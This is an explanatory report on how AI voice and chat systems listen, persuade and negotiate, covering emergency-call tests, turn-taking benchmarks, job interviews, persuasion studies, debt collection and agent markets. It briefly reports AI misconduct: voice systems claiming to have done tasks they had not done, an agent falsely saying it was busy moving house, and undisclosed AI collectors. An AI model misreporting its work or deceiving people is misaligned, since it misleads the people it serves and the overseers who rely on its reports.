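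People may choose a human listener even when they rate AI empathy higher, as participants did in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. A crisis line that switched to AI could therefore get higher ratings for its replies but fewer callers. The preference may weaken as people get used to AI. *Third-party evaluators* describes another experiment, in which people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI.

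People can also feel heard without having been understood. A patient who forgets to mention a symptom may be pleased with a warm reply that doesn't address it.

### Acting on the voice

Suppose an emergency call drops and the dispatcher calls back. The caller says that nothing is wrong but is crying. A transcript of their words alone would read like a false alarm.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as the dispatcher. They chose systems that take in speech directly, because a system that works from a transcript can't react to tone of voice. All four ended the call with the crying caller every time. In two other scenarios, a frightened customer authorised a bank transfer of $8,400 and a sarcastic caller agreed to volunteer at a food drive. In 59 of 60 calls where the voice contradicted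 the words, the system followed the words.

Three of the four systems reliably detected the distress, fear or sarcasm when the researchers played them the recording and asked directly. A text model that received only the words never detected the distress or the fear in 20 attempts at each. Bartelds and colleagues also instructed the systems not to act on the words alone if the voice suggested distress or coercion. The systems then referred frightened callers' transfers to bank staff in 15 of 20 cases, but stayed on the line with only one of 20 crying callers.

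The study was small, with five calls per condition, and it used synthetic voices. Five human listeners always heard the intended emotion in the emotional recordings, but in four of 15 judgements they also heard it in the neutral ones. The results show that perceiving an emotion and acting on it are different abilities, but they don't show how often real calls go wrong, because the researchers designed the scenarios so that the voice conflicted with the words.

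How much a transcript loses depends on the question. For *SpeechSense* (2026), researchers trained models to recognise a speaker's attitude from short recordings. The best model with access to the audio was right 57% of the time, and the best with only the text was right 27%. On most other questions, models do worse with speech than with text. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), all four models scored lower on spoken questions than on the same questions in writing. On a set of reasoning questions that included acoustic cues, however, one of them scored 34 points higher with the audio, although part of that gain came from how it formatted its answers.

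### Knowing when to speak

Earlier voice assistants waited for silence, transcribed what they heard and then replied. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, so it can stop when somebody interrupts. It can also produce backchannels, sounds such as "mm-hmm" that show attention without taking over the conversation.

*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays recordings to a system and counts how often it takes the turn. The system should do so when the speaker finishes or interrupts, but not when the speaker only pauses. These aims conflict because a system that talks at every silence never misses its turn but also cuts in at every pause. One system in *D2* (2026) took its turn 99% of the time, after about half a second, but held back in only 21% of pauses. Another, BayLing-Duplex, held back in 72% of pauses but took its turn only 86% of the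 time, after more than five seconds. A patient searching for a word would probably prefer BayLing-Duplex, while a customer ordering a pizza would probably prefer the faster system.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured timing during simulated customer-service calls with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. The table shows how systems from three companies did in early 2026.

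| Company | Average reaction time | Responded or stopped when needed | Interruptions per 100 caller turns | Ignored sounds that needed no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.90 s | 100% | 14 | 6% |
| Google | 1.14 s | 69% | 21 | 54% |
| xAI | 1.15 s | 83% | 84 | 57% |

OpenAI's system was the quickest and always responded, but it reacted to nearly every cough, murmur and remark to someone else in the room. In one call, Google's system asked a customer which of two problems to deal with first. The customer interrupted with the answer, and the system stopped talking, then stayed silent for five seconds.

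A system can also score well on timing while listening poorly. Bhosale and colleagues note that a system that does none of the work can still score almost perfectly at ignoring distractions and do well on turn-taking. *EchoChain* (2026) similarly criticizes early versions of Full-Duplex-Bench for checking whether a system yields to an interruption but not whether its next answer takes account of what the person said.

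### The same tasks by text and by phone

τ-Voice reuses 278 tasks from a text benchmark, which allows a direct comparison between writing and speech. The tasks include returning goods, changing flights and sorting out phone plans. A call succeeds if the company's records are correct at the end and the system has given the caller the required information.

| System and conditions | Tasks completed |
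|---|---|
| GPT-5, by text | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, by text | 54% |
| Best voice system, clear calls | 51% |
| Best voice system, realistic calls | 38% |

Most of the 34-point gap between GPT-5 and the best voice system on clear calls may come from the need to answer quickly, rather than from speech itself. GPT-5 reasons at length before it replies, which a system on the phone can't do without a long silence. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason this way, was only three points ahead of the best voice system. The errors fit this explanation. Among 43 failed clear calls on tasks that text models could do, the researchers blamed 13 on the voice system's logic and ten on its transcription. In some failures, the system claimed to have done things it hadn't, such as updating a delivery address.

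Under realistic conditions in the retail tasks, varied accents lowered success by an average of 10 percentage points, interruptions and other natural turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. Accents lowered success by 18 points for xAI's system and by one point for Google's. The accents were synthetic, so Ray and colleagues treat these figures as indicative.

Voice systems have improved quickly since then. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) reported that a leading voice assistant solved 6.1% of a set of mathematical problems, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5 in text. The best result on τ-Voice rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, after xAI added explicit reasoning, according to *𝜏-voice*, a page from Sierra, which built the benchmark. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites the public leaderboard as showing that OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 had reached 81.7% by October.

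GPT-Live-1's score is close to GPT-5's 85% by text, but GPT-Live-1 had help from GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model that might score even higher by text. Scores also depend on who runs the test. The xAI system with 67% on the leaderboard scored 52.1% when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ran it, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. The same system was the best of five on Bhosale and colleagues' harder set of tasks, which includes directing a pedestrian through unfamiliar streets, and it succeeded 49% of the time. The five did not include GPT-Live-1.

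The simulated callers may inflate all these scores. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated caller is more patient than real customers and has a perfect memory. The participants who left out symptoms in the medical study lacked that patience and perfect memory.

### Remembering a request that changes

GPT-Live-1 keeps talking while another model does the harder work in the background. This prevents long silences but makes it harder to remember what the caller asked for, because the caller can change a request while the system is still working.

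In one of Wang, Cai and colleagues' examples, someone asks for a small browser game and also has a snack budget, then later says "make it sixty dollars". A system that links this to the wrong task will change the game instead of the budget. The system also has to apply the sixty dollars to tonight only and keep the usual budget at forty. If the person interrupts an answer after three words, the system shouldn't treat the rest as heard.

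To deal with this, the researchers added a component that keeps a record of every request and checks each change against it. With the speech and background models unchanged, the number of τ-Voice tasks completed rose from 29 to 192 out of 278. With two other speech models, it rose only from 29 to 38 and from 2 to 33, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the rest of the system.

*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that the best model in May 2026 passed 48% of the time on a spoken test of remembering instructions, staying consistent and following corrections over several turns. A test with one prompt and one answer would miss most of these errors.

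### AI voices in job interviews

The crying caller and the medical study both suggest that written tests overstate how well AI listens. But written tests also don't measure improvements in voice systems, such as interrupting people less often. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the language-teaching company Speak cut interruptions of learners by almost 80% with the new model, compared with earlier systems that waited for turns.

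The best evidence of useful real-time listening comes from job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) ran an experiment with about 70,000 people applying for real jobs through a recruitment firm. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the main comparison covers the 53,660 applications in the first two groups. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire.

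Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. In the 2025 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that they were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it 30 days later. Both figures count all applicants, so the 30-day gain came from more people starting, and new employees stayed at about the same rate in both groups. The later version found no decline in the productivity of those hired, which makes it less likely that the AI just made weak applicants look good. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI, whereas people in the empathy studies preferred humans. People may want different things from an interviewer than from someone they confide in, or the applicants may just have liked the convenient scheduling.

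One explanation, based on the interview transcripts, is that the AI's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' but still responded to what each applicant said, and tended to collect more information relevant to hiring. The models in the medical study failed at this part of listening because they often didn't ask for missing information. Collecting the right information is easier in a job interview because the topics are set in advance, whereas a medical chatbot has to work out what to ask from whatever the patient mentions first.

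The experiment doesn't show that AI can do all of a recruiter's listening. Applicants convey most of what they need to in words, and human recruiters, who still made the decisions, could notice when they didn't. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and applicants found the AI's voice significantly less natural, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, so the firm saved less of their time than the number of automated interviews would suggest.

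## Persuasion and negotiation

A grader can mark a charity appeal for its arguments and tone, but researchers can only find out whether it persuades by testing it on people who are open to persuasion. They usually ask participants for an opinion before and after they talk to the persuader, then compare the change with that of a control group who talked about something else. If agreement with a policy rises from 40 to 52 on a 100-point scale, and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the persuader has raised agreement by 11 points. Other studies measure what people do afterwards, such as donating money or repaying a debt.

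Many of these experiments take place by typed chat, so the task is interactive but entirely in text.

### Debates and quizzes

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people held short debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received demographic information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

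The evidence that models persuade better when they know whom they are talking to is now weaker. An *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without information about the other person is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). The data are compatible with no benefit or with a large one.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz because quiz questions, unlike opinions, have right answers. Of 1,242 participants, 888 took the quiz and 354 tried to persuade quiz takers by live chat. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, which was wrong about half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same job with other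 quiz takers.

| Answer the persuader promoted | Quiz takers who chose it with Claude | Quiz takers who chose it with a paid person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

The 88.6% includes people who would have answered correctly anyway, so the gap between Claude and the human persuaders is more informative than either figure alone. This gap was largest when the persuader promoted a wrong answer. Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' did not.

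*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations). Differences in the model, the subject and the design of the conversation together explained about 82% of the variation between studies, although the number of studies was small.

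### One message or a conversation

A benchmark that asks for a single message can't measure how a model responds when the reader replies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasion through conversation with persuasion through a single message. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Other participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model.

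GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further in a conversation than with a single message, a gain of 41%. GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further, a gain of 52%, which implies about 7 points for its message and 10.5 for its conversation. Part of the gain may come from the extra material in a conversation rather than from adapting to the other person, but a test that asks for one short answer would not measure the gain in either case.

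Telling models to provide facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect to 10.60 points, from 8.34 when they were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling them to use deep canvassing, a method based on listening and sharing personal stories, made them less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

Extra training could also make models more persuasive. The researchers trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9. By contrast, giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

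### Debaters and professional canvassers

Most earlier comparisons used ordinary survey participants. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary participants and selected roughly the best tenth. The best performers in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

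Participants discussed one of ten British policy issues, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Change in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
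| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

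Speed seems to explain much of the AI's lead. Debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of people and models, this number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

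The chat software may have exaggerated the human disadvantage, because people couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply. At a real charity or campaign, a worker could paste in a prepared paragraph and edit it.

### Real donations and fading effects

In a further experiment, 2,888 people had the chance to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who did gave more.

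This is direct evidence of changed behaviour, but the stakes were tiny. The firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors in its earlier work for the charity, or about £36 each. The canvassers also worked by typed chat, which may not have suited their experience.

The effects faded over time. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, they contacted participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A new £1 donation test, about four and a half months after the first, showed no remaining effect from Claude or the canvassers.

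How long persuasion needs to last depends on the job. A charity needs a donor to stay persuaded only until they pay if it wants one gift, but for years if it wants monthly gifts.

### When a text score is too low

Written tests can measure some kinds of persuasion. A lawyer addressing a jury has to speak, but political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and volunteers hold typed conversations with voters. Nearly all the persuasion in jobs like these happens in text. However, a model's score on a single written answer could be well below what it would achieve in conversation with good instructions, so the score can't be treated as an upper limit on its ability to persuade.

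SAFI scores single answers of this kind, and its scoring favors longer ones. Persuasive conversations also tend to be longer, but when Hackenburg and colleagues considered the number of words and the number of factual claims together, persuasiveness was more strongly associated with the number of claims. Padding an answer could therefore raise its SAFI score without making it much more persuasive.

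A high score from a better grader could still be misleading. A grader might prefer a moving story, but human persuaders who relied on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. A grader who deducted points for false claims could also rank persuaders differently than their conversation partners would. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

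A live trial can show that a fundraiser's messages bring in money, but someone still has to read the messages carefully to check whether the charity does what the fundraiser promises.

### Calls to late borrowers

Writing long messages quickly would probably be less of an advantage on the phone. At 150 words a minute, reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and most people would interrupt before the end. The best evidence from phone calls also involves a much less pleasant request than asking for a donation from a bonus.

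*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls from a Chinese online lender to borrowers who had missed a payment. AI and human callers both explained the consequences of not paying and tried to get a promise to pay. Each month, the lender randomly selected 10% of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). AI called half of these borrowers for the first five days, then people took over. People called the other half throughout.

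By the fifth day, the value of repayments from the AI group, as a share of the overdue amount, was 12 percentage points lower. The gap fell to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day 30, after people had taken over. It barely narrowed over the next 11 months.

The lender permanently assigned nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less to AI, which allowed a second comparison, between borrowers just below and just above that threshold. These borrowers should be similar, apart from who calls them. AI was 9 points behind after about a month and still about 5 points behind after a year.

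To find out why, Choi and colleagues examined the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on AI within ten seconds, but the conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average. The share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with AI, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise made to AI.

One proposed reason is that people feel less obliged to a machine. Breaking a promise is unpleasant partly because it wrongs somebody, and people may not think they can wrong a machine. Admitting to a missed payment may also be less embarrassing when no person is listening. If these explanations are right, the same words would have less effect coming from a machine, as in the studies of feeling heard.

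A simpler explanation is that the AI was bad at conversation. It had five upgrades during the study, mainly to its speech recognition and understanding. The largest, in late 2021, raised repayments over the first five days by 3 points. Total repayments didn't rise much, though, because the human callers who took over on day six had harder cases left and collected less. Current voice systems are far better, so the 12-point gap is probably out of date.

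Poor conversation doesn't easily explain the lasting effects. When borrowers first heard from an inexperienced human caller, the loss disappeared within a few days. Those who first heard from AI were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. They may have concluded that the lender wasn't serious about collecting, or resented the call.

By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports another pair of field experiments in which AI loan collectors that didn't reveal they were AI displayed the required emotions more accurately than employees did. The AI collected 49% to 94% more than employees when the emotion suited the situation, but didn't always do better otherwise. AI can therefore beat people at collecting debts by phone or message in some conditions. The result also fits the idea that how obliged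 borrowers feel depends on who they think they are dealing with.

In a 2019 study by Luo and others, described by Choi and colleagues, AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers, but sales fell by 80% when the AI identified itself at the start of the call. Labelling written political messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, even though an AI label makes people feel less heard. Customers in the sales trial may simply have used the disclosure as a reason to end an unwanted call.

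The debt and donation experiments differ in too many ways to show that voice makes AI less persuasive. In the debt experiment, AI callers from about 2021 asked people for money they owed, while in the donation experiment a 2026 model asked for part of a £1 bonus. A trial with the same model, request and people, by chat and by phone, would separate the effect of voice from these other differences.

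### Bargaining with someone who can refuse

A negotiator also has to account for another person's interests. Suppose a seller will accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to $65. Any price between the two leaves both better off, but neither knows the other's limit. A prompt that states both limits reduces the problem to arithmetic. If a prompt gives only the seller's limit and asks for an opening offer, the test ends before the buyer replies, so the model never has to decide whether the buyer's "final offer" is really final.

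Having agents bargain with each other is a better test. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for language model agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations across several scenarios. The results suggest that established negotiation theory is still useful for AI agents, but that their negotiations with each other also require new theory. Since models were on both sides, the competition did not test whether an agent could persuade a person.

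In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and which of their belongings they wanted to sell. An agent then bargained for each employee without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Eloundou and colleagues had imagined similar software, which nobody had yet built, when they gave negotiation half a point.

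Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some agents used the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Client satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent negotiated, because clients don't see the price another agent could have got.

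Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices the aggressive sellers had set. A prompt that asks for a tough negotiating message might therefore produce an impressive one that doesn't get the seller a better deal.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested how well agents could predict what their clients wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked with Claude for about five minutes about their tastes, and had an agent trade the book for one they would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs. That is about 27 of 45 pairs, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

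In Project Deal, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. One agent bought its client the same snowboard he already owned. A written negotiation scenario usually states what the client wants, which removes this problem.

Anthropic reran the book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. It is therefore risky to judge current agents by older ones, as with SAFI's scores.

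Success in one-to-one bargaining may not carry over to a market. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which a software agent trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer deals when rivals competed for the same scarce demand. This agent was not a language model, but the same weakness could affect any negotiator tested only in a single conversation.

A negotiator also has to resist persuasion. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal staff talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Anthropic reported that Claude, running an earlier office shop, failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of drinks that cost $15. Both are anecdotes about particular systems, but a prompt that asks only for a sales pitch would not reveal either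 mistake.

### In-person sales, long relationships and promises

None of these experiments tested a machine selling face to face. A car seller can see a customer glance at the price or keep returning to one model, and can suggest a test drive. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that rapport may matter more in person. They also cite evidence against assuming that being there in person gives a large advantage. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and adding skilled listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive. But those studies were about opinions, and buying a car is a much bigger commitment.

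Long relationships are also mostly untested. The persuaders in the text experiments were strangers to the people they met, while an account manager may have known a client for ten years. The nearest evidence comes from the quiz, where Claude's influence declined over ten questions, and from the borrowers who kept paying late after AI calls. Neither is much like a business relationship, because Claude was promoting wrong answers about half the time and the borrowers hadn't chosen to talk to a debt collector.

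Clients also need to know who is responsible if a promise is broken. One agent in Project Deal falsely claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. That did no harm, and the employees honoured the deals their agents made, including one for an afternoon with a colleague's dog, but they were colleagues who had volunteered. If a sales agent promises a factory delivery by Friday and the parts don't arrive, the customer will want someone to fix the problem or pay for it. Anthropic notes that legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf don't yet exist. A trial of a sales agent would have to continue after the sale and count late deliveries, refunds and repeat customers.
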